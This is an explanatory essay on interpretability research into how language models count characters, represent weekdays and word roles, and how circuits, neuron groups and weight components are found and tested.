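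Emails, source code and scanned articles often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict its line breaks too. A language model can't see how much room is left, as a person can, because it receives only a list of tokens without their lengths. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line is 42 characters long and ends with "atomic number 13, also called". Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should break the line first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it hasn't produced yet.

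### How an attribution graph works

The researchers started with an attribution graph, a diagram of how latents influence each other and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. SAEs are awkward for this because they describe activations at one point in the network, and the MLP layers between two such points mix latents in non-linear ways. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

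a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1,ℓ a_1 + D_2,ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the activations of that layer's latents, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP output. E and D are weight matrices. Training uses the same kind of loss as an SAE.

Substituting these estimates for the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that this version corrects each estimate by adding its reconstruction error. It also keeps the original model's attention patterns from that prompt, which determine how much each head reads from each earlier token. Its output matches the original's exactly only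 because of these corrections, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

With attention fixed, latents affect each other linearly. If a latent has an activation of 2 and its weight to a later latent is 0.5, it adds 1 to the later latent's input. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones because the graph doesn't explain where they come from. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

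The researchers then group similar latents by hand into "supernodes". When the model abbreviated the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, three latents responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the abbreviation, so the researchers treated the three as one unit. Someone studying capital letters might separate them. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that produced all the groupings they needed. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve. The units in a published graph therefore depend partly on the behaviour the researchers want to explain.

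For the line-break study, Gurnee and colleagues used a related dictionary of 10 million latents. In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, latents for the previous line's width and the position in the current line activate latents for the distance to the limit. The distance latents combine with latents for the planned word "aluminum" to activate a latent that predicts a line break.

### Ten latents and a twisting curve

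At the word "called", two position latents were active, one covering about 35 to 55 characters and the other about 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues found ten such latents. Their ranges overlap and widen at higher counts, and for most counts, two are active.

The overlap suggested that the latents were approximating something continuous. To look for it, the researchers averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these 150 points. The points form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, because a single number specifies a position on it even though it bends through six dimensions. The ten latents alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near their own directions.

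A curve that ripples through a few dimensions can keep neighbouring counts distinct without very large activations or many dimensions. A straight line would be simpler, and a linear probe could predict the count very accurately (R² = 0.985), but to keep 150 counts far enough apart on a line, the model would need very large activations for the highest ones. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

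Gurnee and colleagues tested the six-dimensional subspace in two ways. They ablated the directions along which the averages vary most, in a single early layer, and compared the result with ablating a random subspace of the same size. The effect was large only when the next token was a line break. They also changed the apparent count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt by computing

new activation = old activation − average at count 42 + average at count c

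for different values of c, in three neighbouring layers. They adjusted the previous word, "also", to a count six lower so that the two words stayed consistent. Changing only the part of the activation inside the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but it doesn't favour the curve over the latents. Each inserted average lies on the curve, but the ten latents can also nearly reproduce it. The interventions changed positions in the subspace, not the activations of individual latents. The evidence for the latents is mainly that they respond to clear ranges of counts and together reproduce the curve.

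*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) later tested whether line breaking could be taught through the geometry. Training a model on the task itself gave an error of 4.6 characters. Training it to match an idealised helix gave an error of 7.3, and training it to represent a count that a probe could read gave 7.9. The helix was a slightly better target than the count, but neither captured everything that training on the task improved.

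### What each description makes easier

The curve is most useful for explaining how the model compares the current count with the line width. An attention head attends most to the earlier tokens whose vectors have the largest inner product with a vector from the current token. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for line width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is almost full.

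A circle is enough to show why this works. Suppose a count i has an angle of 2i degrees, a width k has an angle of 2k degrees, and the head rotates counts forward by 10 degrees. The inner product is

cos(2i + 10 − 2k)

which is largest when k is i + 5, whatever the width. The head therefore responds most strongly with five characters left in a line of 50 or a line of 80. If the model stored both numbers on straight lines, their product would only increase with the count and have no such peak. On a circle the peak is shallow, since having eight characters left would still score 0.995. The extra bends in the real curve make it sharper.

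The latents can describe the same comparison, but only through many separate interactions. If ten latents represented the count and another ten the width, a full account would need up to 100 weights between them, and a list of those weights wouldn't make the rotation obvious. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complication a "complexity tax". After finding one rotating head, they correctly predicted that the model would need others to give the output enough curvature. For example, one head produces similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, but heads with different offsets distinguish these cases. Together the heads produce a curve in two dimensions that accounts for 92% of the variance.

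The geometry also simplifies the last step. The remaining space and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary gives an actual line break a higher score than a non-break 91% of the time. The boundary doesn't explain how the model handles words made of several tokens.

The latents were more useful for finding the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without them and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model represents line width separately from the current count. They also relied entirely on latents for the steps that involve meaning, such as choosing "aluminum", where there is no obvious curve to look for.

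But even the latents were hard to recognise. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on text with known line widths. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the setup with open-weight models, also documents position latents whose automatic descriptions were wrong.

Attribution graphs are weak here because the comparison happens in the attention pattern, which the standard method holds fixed. The graphs show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some graphs "essentially useless". If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the head found it by matching "Aunt". Finding the rotation in the line-break study required a further analysis of attention.

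### Do the latents and the curve say the same thing?

Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as dual views of "the same underlying object". A quarter circle shows how far they translate into each other. Suppose the model stores a value as the point (cos θ, sin θ), with θ between 0° and 90°. Two latents along the axes reconstruct the point at 30° as

(0.87, 0.5) = 0.87 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1)

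If the dictionary also has a latent at 45°, another exact reconstruction is

(0.87, 0.5) = 0.37 × (1, 0) + 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71)

We can calculate the angle from either pair of activations and the latents' directions, but the angle doesn't tell us which latents to use. The usual sparsity penalty favours the version with the latent at 45°, since its activations add up to 1.07 instead of 1.37. More latents would lower the penalty further, towards 1. Many dictionaries therefore fit the curve, and which one we get depends on the training method and dictionary size.

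In the line-break study, dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues call this division "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it. The similarity is some evidence for a canonical division, since the quarter circle would lead us to expect larger dictionaries to divide the curve more and more finely. But it doesn't show that the latents are atomic, which Leask and colleagues require of canonical units. The comparison also varied the dictionaries' size but not their assumptions about geometry, which can determine what an SAE finds.

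Some feature splitting also occurred. Three latents were active between about 20 and 45 characters, but one responded at every line width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the line's end. The curve averages over line widths, so it omits this distinction and doesn't contain exactly the same information as the full set of latents. One could add line width as a second variable and describe a surface instead.

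Addition is another example of an imperfect translation. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found latents for sums that end in 5 and for sums near 92. Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition in language models using low-dimensional subspaces for a number's size and its remainders, similar to the clock algorithm. The two accounts are mostly compatible, but some important latents, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't have a simple description in terms of waves. This suggests that the low-dimensional account is incomplete.

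### Weekdays on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. It tests whether features are irreducible, which roughly means that they don't split into lower-dimensional features that vary independently or never occur together. For example, the two coordinates of a point on a unit circle aren't independent, because if one is 1, the other must be 0. The paper also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to add days and months. So even if a direction is the natural unit for some properties, a plane may be the smallest sensible unit for a weekday.

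A circle also has positions between Monday and Tuesday, but it is less clear that the model uses them. The 2024 paper reported that the circles respect a continuous notion of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) looked for intermediate positions in short excerpts of ordinary text that end in a weekday. It replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removes any shift that affects all weekdays equally. The surrounding text mainly shifted the seven points together rather than rotating them into the gaps between weekdays.

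Both findings could be right if intermediate positions matter only in unusual prompts. But for ordinary text, seven separate points in a plane may be a better description than a continuous ring. The curve for character counts has stronger support, because 150 closely spaced counts lie along it and the model's comparison depends on their order.

### Units made from a word and its role

A list of directions can also hide structures other than curves. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose that networks instead combine each word, or filler, with a role such as subject or object. The combination is a tensor product, which multiplies every number in the role vector by every number in the filler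 vector.

Suppose the fillers are cats = (2, 1) and dogs = (1, 3), and the roles are subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Then cats as subject is (2, 1, 0, 0) and dogs as object is (0, 0, 1, 3). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

cats chase dogs: (2, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 3) = (2, 1, 1, 3)

dogs chase cats: (1, 3, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 2, 1) = (1, 3, 2, 1)

The full model then applies a linear transformation and adds a constant, so the pattern needn't be visible in individual neurons.

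To test the proposal, McCoy and colleagues trained a model with this structure to imitate a network's representations. They inserted the imitations into the network and checked whether it still gave the right output. Behaviour changed little, both in small networks that manipulate lists and in large language models. They could also edit one combination at a time. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the language model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

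One could still give every combination of word and role its own direction, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". With 10,000 words and ten roles, this would take 100,000 vectors, compared with 10,010 if words and roles were stored separately. McCoy and colleagues provide stronger evidence for separate storage than this saving does. They fitted their model to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the model also worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If the directions were unrelated, there would be no way to predict the missing one from the others.

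The two descriptions are again compatible for individual activations, since a filler in a role is still a direction and an SAE could in principle have a latent for it. But a list of latents omits how the directions are related. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes something similar, with one feature for a token X, another for "the previous token was X" and a third for "say X". Olah suggests there that the later directions are often linear transformations of the original one. Combining a filler with a fixed role is also a linear transformation, so "previous token" could be treated as a role.

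The role and filler vectors are not unique. Doubling every filler vector and halving every role vector leaves all the products the same, and the final linear transformation can absorb more complicated changes. This matters little if the unit is the relation between a word and its role rather than the particular numbers. The choice of roles to test matters more, because the researcher has to specify them before fitting the model. A good fit supports the chosen roles, but another set might also fit.

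### Is the shorter description truer?

The rotation and the role-filler scheme are shorter descriptions than the corresponding lists of interactions and directions. Both also correctly predicted things the researchers hadn't fitted, which is a good reason to think they describe real structure. Brevity alone is a weaker reason, partly because length depends on what we count. In six dimensions, the directions of the ten count latents take 60 numbers to write down, plus the weights that determine when the latents are active. The 150 points on the curve take 900. A formula could shorten the description of the curve considerably, and sums of waves do approximate the curve well, but someone first has to find the formula and check what it leaves out.

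A shorter account of a circuit can also be false. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrates this with a small network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is +1 or −1. The first layer computes whether the inputs in each pair differ, and the second computes whether both pairs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they know that the network uses two steps. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder that reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 input combinations without activating any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents detected whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. But removing the connection between the two layers breaks the original network, which someone relying on the one-step circuit wouldn't expect.

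The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose a latent contributes a vector of length 1 to one layer. If the same latent adds an equally long contribution to a second layer, the combined length rises from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. If another latent makes the second contribution, the total rises to 2. An early latent that writes the final answer can therefore incur a smaller penalty than a later latent that computes it from intermediate results.

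The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active latents as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. This fits the explanation but doesn't show which active latents skipped a real step. A commenter on the post argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for a test on values other than +1 and −1. That test would be useful, but the circuit already wrongly predicts what happens when someone removes the intermediate results, which is a serious error for anyone who wants to know how the network works.

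Ameisen and colleagues had warned of the same risk. In graphs of one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. The team mostly considers the shorter paths an advantage, because several layers may just amplify the same feature. But when the model completed such an analogy with "Denmark", the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other across layers, and the cross-layer graph hid this. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

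They also say that even perfect reconstruction gives "no guarantee" that the replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original, and they test whether it does by changing activations in both models. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. The graph was more reliable for individual arrows, and one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. An attribution graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses about particular steps, but a long chain of arrows needs its own tests before being treated as the model's circuit.

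## Groups of neurons and the choice of intervention

An attribution graph suggests which parts of a network produced an answer, and researchers can test this by changing those parts and seeing whether the answer changes. Goodfire, an American AI startup, published an example in October 2026. Its researchers gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, a riddle about the Pride Lands, where *The Lion King* takes place. The correct answer was "Scar", the villain who kills Simba's father. When they removed 18 neurons that an attribution graph had linked to the film, the model answered "Simba". According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, the probability of "Scar" was then 0.24, compared with 0.91 when the researchers removed 18 random neurons from the same layers as a control.

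### Are neurons the natural parts after all?

The example illustrates Cammarata's larger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks and that the field gave up on them too early. If this is right, many of the difficulties with sparse autoencoders disappear, because the neurons don't depend on a dictionary size or a random seed.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Some of its evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers had found a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. After changes to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, Cammarata could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer, compared with almost none before. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car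 neuron detects pointed objects. The neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The lack of response to the last two makes the new label more convincing, since it would be easy to find a vague word that covers cats and cars.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and each sign is a pole.) He warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on a related model, reports that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. So a description that covers only strong activations can account for most of what the neurons contribute. The paper's neuron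 descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy test.

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, that would not settle how a network works. The three neurons in the hand-built XOR network had clear meanings, but the network still fitted two algorithms. In the Hindustan Times article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning might have a different role in combination with others. The Lion King example depends on such a combination, since the researchers removed 18 neurons together. It doesn't show whether removing 17 would have been enough, or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

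### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Ömer Tekin Yavuz's preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines these questions in smaller models. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, few enough to test them all. Testing every subset of 18 neurons would take 64 times as many runs.

The first experiment used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the model's output score for the correct letter minus its score for the other. He chose 12 neurons from two layers, mostly by how much the margin fell, or was expected to fall, when each neuron was set to zero.

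Setting all twelve to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while doing the same to twelve random neurons barely changed it. The effects of the selected neurons added up almost perfectly, and they carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones. By the usual standards, the twelve look like a group of neurons that help the model recall capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their activations on other capital questions. The margin changed by about 1% at most, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. The twelve neurons therefore seem to carry neither the name of the capital nor the letter of the answer.

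The two results are compatible because the neurons' activations hardly vary. Their typical size was 2.53, but they typically differed from their average over other questions by only 0.12. Resampling therefore changes the activations by roughly a twentieth as much as zeroing does, and since the effects were nearly additive, a 27% effect should shrink to one or two per cent. The model needs the signal from these neurons to answer well, but that signal is nearly the same whether the question is about France or Sweden.

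### What each replacement value tests

Setting a neuron to zero tests whether the model depends on the neuron's usual activity, while resampling tests only whether the model depends on how that activity varies across the inputs the experimenter samples. Patching narrows the test to one chosen difference between two inputs.

Neither result on the capital questions is a mistake, because which neurons to include depends on the question being asked. Someone who wants to know what the model needs in order to answer two-option questions should include the twelve neurons, while someone who wants to know where it represents Paris should leave them out. The disagreement would be a problem only if both researchers described their result as "the neurons for capital cities".

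The set of inputs matters for the same reason. Resampling from other capital questions can't detect a signal that all capital questions share. If the replacement values came from recipes or football reports, the same neurons might vary a lot, and replacing their values might reduce the margin, but Yavuz did not try this. A finding that resampling has no effect is therefore incomplete without the source of the replacement values.

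This also shows a limitation of the comparison with random neurons in the Lion King example. On the capital questions, the selected neurons easily beat random ones but showed no sign of carrying information about the particular question. According to Yavuz, Goodfire's public account doesn't specify which kind of ablation the researchers used to remove the 18 neurons. Replacing the neurons' values with those from riddles about other films would better test whether they carry information about *The Lion King*.

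The answer "Simba" is not a random word, but a general disturbance of the riddle's second step could also produce it. The model has to identify Simba before it can work out who killed his father, and small models that fail such two-step questions typically give the answer to the first step. For instance, when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set, they may answer "Denmark".

### Disjoint groups with the same effect

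Yavuz's second experiment tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on 20 two-step questions, or chains. The models recalled nearly all the separate facts but combined them correctly only about half the time, which left 11, 11 and 10 chains to study, respectively. The margin was now the final answer's score minus the intermediate answer's score, such as "Scar" minus "Simba".

For each chain, Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied 12 neurons' activations into the run on the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 chains. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

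These neurons seem to carry something specific to the chain. Patching them raised the score of the intermediate answer and lowered the score of the final one. When Yavuz patched the same neurons in other chains, using activations from those chains' first steps, the effect was much weaker. But inserting activations from the full question of an unrelated chain also reduced the margin, by about half as much as patching from the matching first step. Part of the effect is therefore disruption, so we can't say the neurons represent only the intermediate answer.

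The whole group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King chain, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In some other chains, one neuron was enough. Many chains also had disjoint subsets, with no neuron in common, that each changed the answer by themselves:

| Model | Chains whose answer the full group changed | Chains with disjoint subsets that each changed it |
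| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model favored the correct answer over the intermediate one by a smaller margin. They existed in 13 of the 15 chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. (At a margin of 4, the model assigns the correct answer about 55 times the probability of the intermediate one.) Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size.

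Simple addition can produce this pattern. Suppose that patching any one of twelve neurons lowers the margin by 1 and that the effects add up. If the margin is 5, patching any six neurons changes the answer, and so does patching the other six. If the margin is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The neurons and their effects are the same in both cases. With a margin of 5, there are 924 different minimal subsets, but a single account of the network explains them all.

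The real effects were roughly additive, with combined effects on average somewhat smaller than the sum of the individual ones. The disjoint subsets may therefore be parts of a single mechanism to which many neurons contribute. Their existence shows that changing the answer is a poor criterion for picking out a unique group of neurons, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has several separate ways of reaching the answer.

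These are small experiments. The largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and Yavuz changed activations only at the last token of the prompt. The selection method favoured neurons that matter individually, so it could miss ones that matter only in combination. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margins, without checking what text the model would generate. For the Lion King chain in Qwen, the four small subsets that were checked against generated text all shared two neurons. The preprint does not cover Goodfire's own 18 neurons, which are in a much larger model.

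### The indirect object circuit and its backups

Circuit research has faced the same problems since one of its best-known results. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes John-and-Mary sentences, a task called indirect object identification. They found a small part of the network that contributes to the task and showed that ablating most of the rest has little effect. Some of the attention heads in that small part, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output.

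When the researchers ablated the name movers, other heads that had been largely inactive began to do the same job. These backup heads are an example of self-repair, and *The Hydra Effect* later described similar compensation between layers. Self-repair makes it hard to measure a component's importance by removing it, because performance may drop only slightly either when the component does little or when other components compensate for its loss.

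Backups can also make the result of a search depend on the order of its steps. ACDC, an automated method, removes connections one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. Suppose either of two components, X and Y, can supply the right name on its own. If ACDC removes X first, the output barely changes, so it leaves X out. Removing Y then breaks the behaviour, so it keeps Y. If it had started with Y, it would have kept X instead. Either circuit works, but it omits one of the two components that can supply the name.

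*All Circuits Lead to Rome* notes that circuits found by patching typically stop working when the rest of the network is set to zero instead of to patched values. To see why, suppose component K always contributes 2 to a total, component V contributes +1 or −1 depending on the input, and the network answers "yes" if the total exceeds 2. The total is then 3 or 1.

- If the experimenter keeps V and sets K to its average, the totals are still 3 and 1. V alone scores 100%.
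- If the experimenter keeps V and sets K to zero, the totals are 1 and −1. The answer is always "no", and V alone scores 50% if both kinds of input are equally common.

The circuit is V alone by one test and both K and V by the other. K resembles the twelve neurons in the capital study because the network depends on it even though it carries no information about the particular input. If the dataset also included inputs on which K contributed −2, K would vary, and resampling from those inputs would detect it too.

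Faithfulness scores therefore depend on both the circuit and the method used to test it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found in 2024 that they are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Yavuz cites similar results by Zhang and Nanda, who found that conclusions from patching depend on how the experimenter disrupts the input and measures success. The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues identified also varied with word frequency in the dataset, though a shared core did most of the copying.

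This dependence is harmless if researchers report which test they used and compare circuits under the same test. However, more than one circuit may pass even a fully specified test.

### Two circuits that almost never overlap

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* provides the strongest evidence that neural networks do not have one correct decomposition into circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues held the network (GPT-2), the task and the ablation constant, setting everything outside the circuit to zero. They also required the circuit to perform the task on its own. The paper calls such a circuit a "sheaf", but "standalone circuit" is clearer.

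The search learns which connections to keep, leaving the network's weights unchanged. To find a second circuit, it adds a penalty for using connections from the one already found:

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

L_fidelity rewards a circuit for doing the task, L_sparsity penalises extra connections, L_complete favours circuits whose removal makes the rest of the network fail, and L_overlap penalises reuse. The λs weight the terms.

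The researchers found two circuits, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the roughly 32,500 connections. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared only 96 connections, the 4.1% overlap mentioned earlier. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the circuits overlap more than expected by chance, despite the penalty.

As the researchers found more of these circuits, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. Even for the three-connection circuit described earlier, the search found a good alternative whichever connection they excluded. This counts against the idea that all successful circuits share the same essential connections and differ only in optional ones.

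Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist and that non-uniqueness is part of the model's normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that several circuits pass the test. The accuracy after removing each circuit is especially puzzling:

| Case | Remove A | Remove B | Keep only A | Keep only B |
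| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either part is enough | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| The task needs both parts | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The two GPT-2 circuits | 46.2% | 45.8% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so removing either circuit makes the network useless at the task. But removing A leaves about 93% of B's connections in place. If B were an independent mechanism that could do the task in the normal network, we would expect it to keep working.

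There are several possible explanations. B may depend on some of the 96 connections it shares with A. The other connections may interfere with B unless A balances them, for example if A supplies a steady signal like K's. The search may also have included connections in A mainly because removing them does damage, which L_complete rewards. One could test the first explanation by removing all of A except the shared connections, and the second by replacing A's contributions with averages instead of zeros.

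Until such tests decide the matter, B's perfect score shows only what the network's weights can do when a researcher silences 96% of the connections, not that B works separately when all of them are active. A search over thousands of connections may also assemble a working circuit that plays no distinct role in the original network, much as a flexible alignment map can make an algorithm fit a network that doesn't run it. This concern fits the paper's own theoretical explanation, which is that low-overlap circuits are to be expected partly because the number of possible subgraphs grows so quickly with the size of the network. With so many candidates, many could pass a weak test even if the network had only one mechanism.

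### Real redundancy and weak tests

Real redundancy is a property of the network. If X and Y can each supply the right name, a researcher can show this by removing X alone, Y alone, and then both, and finding that the behaviour breaks only when both are removed. A description that includes X, Y and the fact that either is enough could be the one correct description. Several circuits qualify only when researchers insist on the smallest circuit, because they then have to omit either X or Y.

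When X and Y back each other up, disrupting one leaves the answer unchanged. Yavuz's disjoint subsets show nearly the opposite. In the chains, disrupting either subset was enough to lose the right answer, so the other subset could not preserve it. The two subsets are interchangeable only for someone who wants to change the answer.

Backup heads are better evidence of real redundancy, because the network itself compensates when the name movers are ablated, and nobody has to search for a replacement circuit. But the backups were largely inactive before the ablation, so they belong in an explanation of what would happen without the name movers, not in an explanation of which heads produced "Mary" on an ordinary run.

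Factual recall also seems to be redundant. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that a language model recalls facts through several paths, and that making it get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output in response to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

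This can be consistent with the chains in which patching one neuron changed the answer. A fact with several paths can be hard to erase even if a small, well-chosen change is enough to make the model say something else. Yavuz studied much smaller models on questions that combine two facts, where the intermediate answer was already a strong competitor. Patching can also add support for that competitor, whereas removing a neuron may not.

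## Splitting a network's weights instead of its activations

If a language model recalls a fact through several paths and many neurons, the part that stores the fact may not be a single neuron, head or layer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for such parts in the weights. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors called parameter components. In the paper's example, a model's knowledge that the sky is blue is one component, even though it involves neurons in several layers. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output on inputs where the model uses the fact, while removing the vector makes no difference on other inputs.

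The proposal assumes that different inputs need different parts of the network. This is one form of modularity, an idea much older than interpretability research.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon gave the classic account of modularity in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. One of his examples is heat flow in a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and poorly insulated partitions between the cubicles in each room.

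Suppose one room has cubicles A and B, at 24 and 16 degrees, and another has C and D, at 12 and 8. Every minute, each cubicle moves 30% of the way towards the temperature of its neighbour in the same room, and 1% of the way towards each cubicle in the other room. After five minutes, A and B are both at about 19.1 degrees and C and D at about 10.9. The differences within rooms have almost disappeared, but the rooms are still about 8 degrees apart. Predictions for the first few minutes in each room can therefore ignore the other room, and later predictions need only take account of its average temperature.

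If every link were equally strong, pairing A with C would be as good as pairing A with B. When some links are weaker than others, someone has to decide how weak the links between groups must be.

Researchers later tested whether trained networks have this structure. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues treated neurons as the nodes of a graph and the sizes of the weights as link strengths. Trained networks were typically easier to divide into groups of neurons than randomly initialised ones, and often easier than random networks with the same distribution of weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber instead searched for the subset of weights that a network needs for each subtask. They found that common networks don't reuse these subsets where one might expect them to.

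Both tests look for modules among the network's existing neurons or weights, so they can miss modules that exist only in other coordinates. Suppose a layer turns the inputs x and y into 2x + y and x + 2y. Each output depends on both inputs, so the neurons look entangled. But the sum of the outputs is 3(x + y) and their difference is x − y, so if we use sums and differences as the coordinates, the layer has two parts that don't interact.

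### Which split of the weights?

The weights of this layer form a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Here are two ways to split it into two components, with a semicolon between rows:

(2, 1; 1, 2) = (2, 0; 1, 0) + (0, 1; 0, 2)

(2, 1; 1, 2) = (1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5)

Both add up to the original weights exactly, which is the first of three properties that Braun and colleagues require. They call this property faithfulness. It is stricter than reproducing the network's behaviour, since different weights can produce the same behaviour. But it leaves as much freedom in how to split the weights as exact reconstruction left in how to split the activation (3, 1).

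The second property, minimality, is that the network should need as few components as possible on any input. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the top split needs one component at a time and the bottom split needs both. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. Which split is more minimal therefore depends on the data as well as the weights. If all four inputs are equally common, the splits tie, because each needs 1.5 components on average.

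The third property, simplicity, means that each component should use as little of the network's machinery as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as one component. Braun and colleagues measure simplicity mainly by rank, the number of independent directions that a matrix reads from. All four components above have rank one, so each reads from one direction and writes to one.

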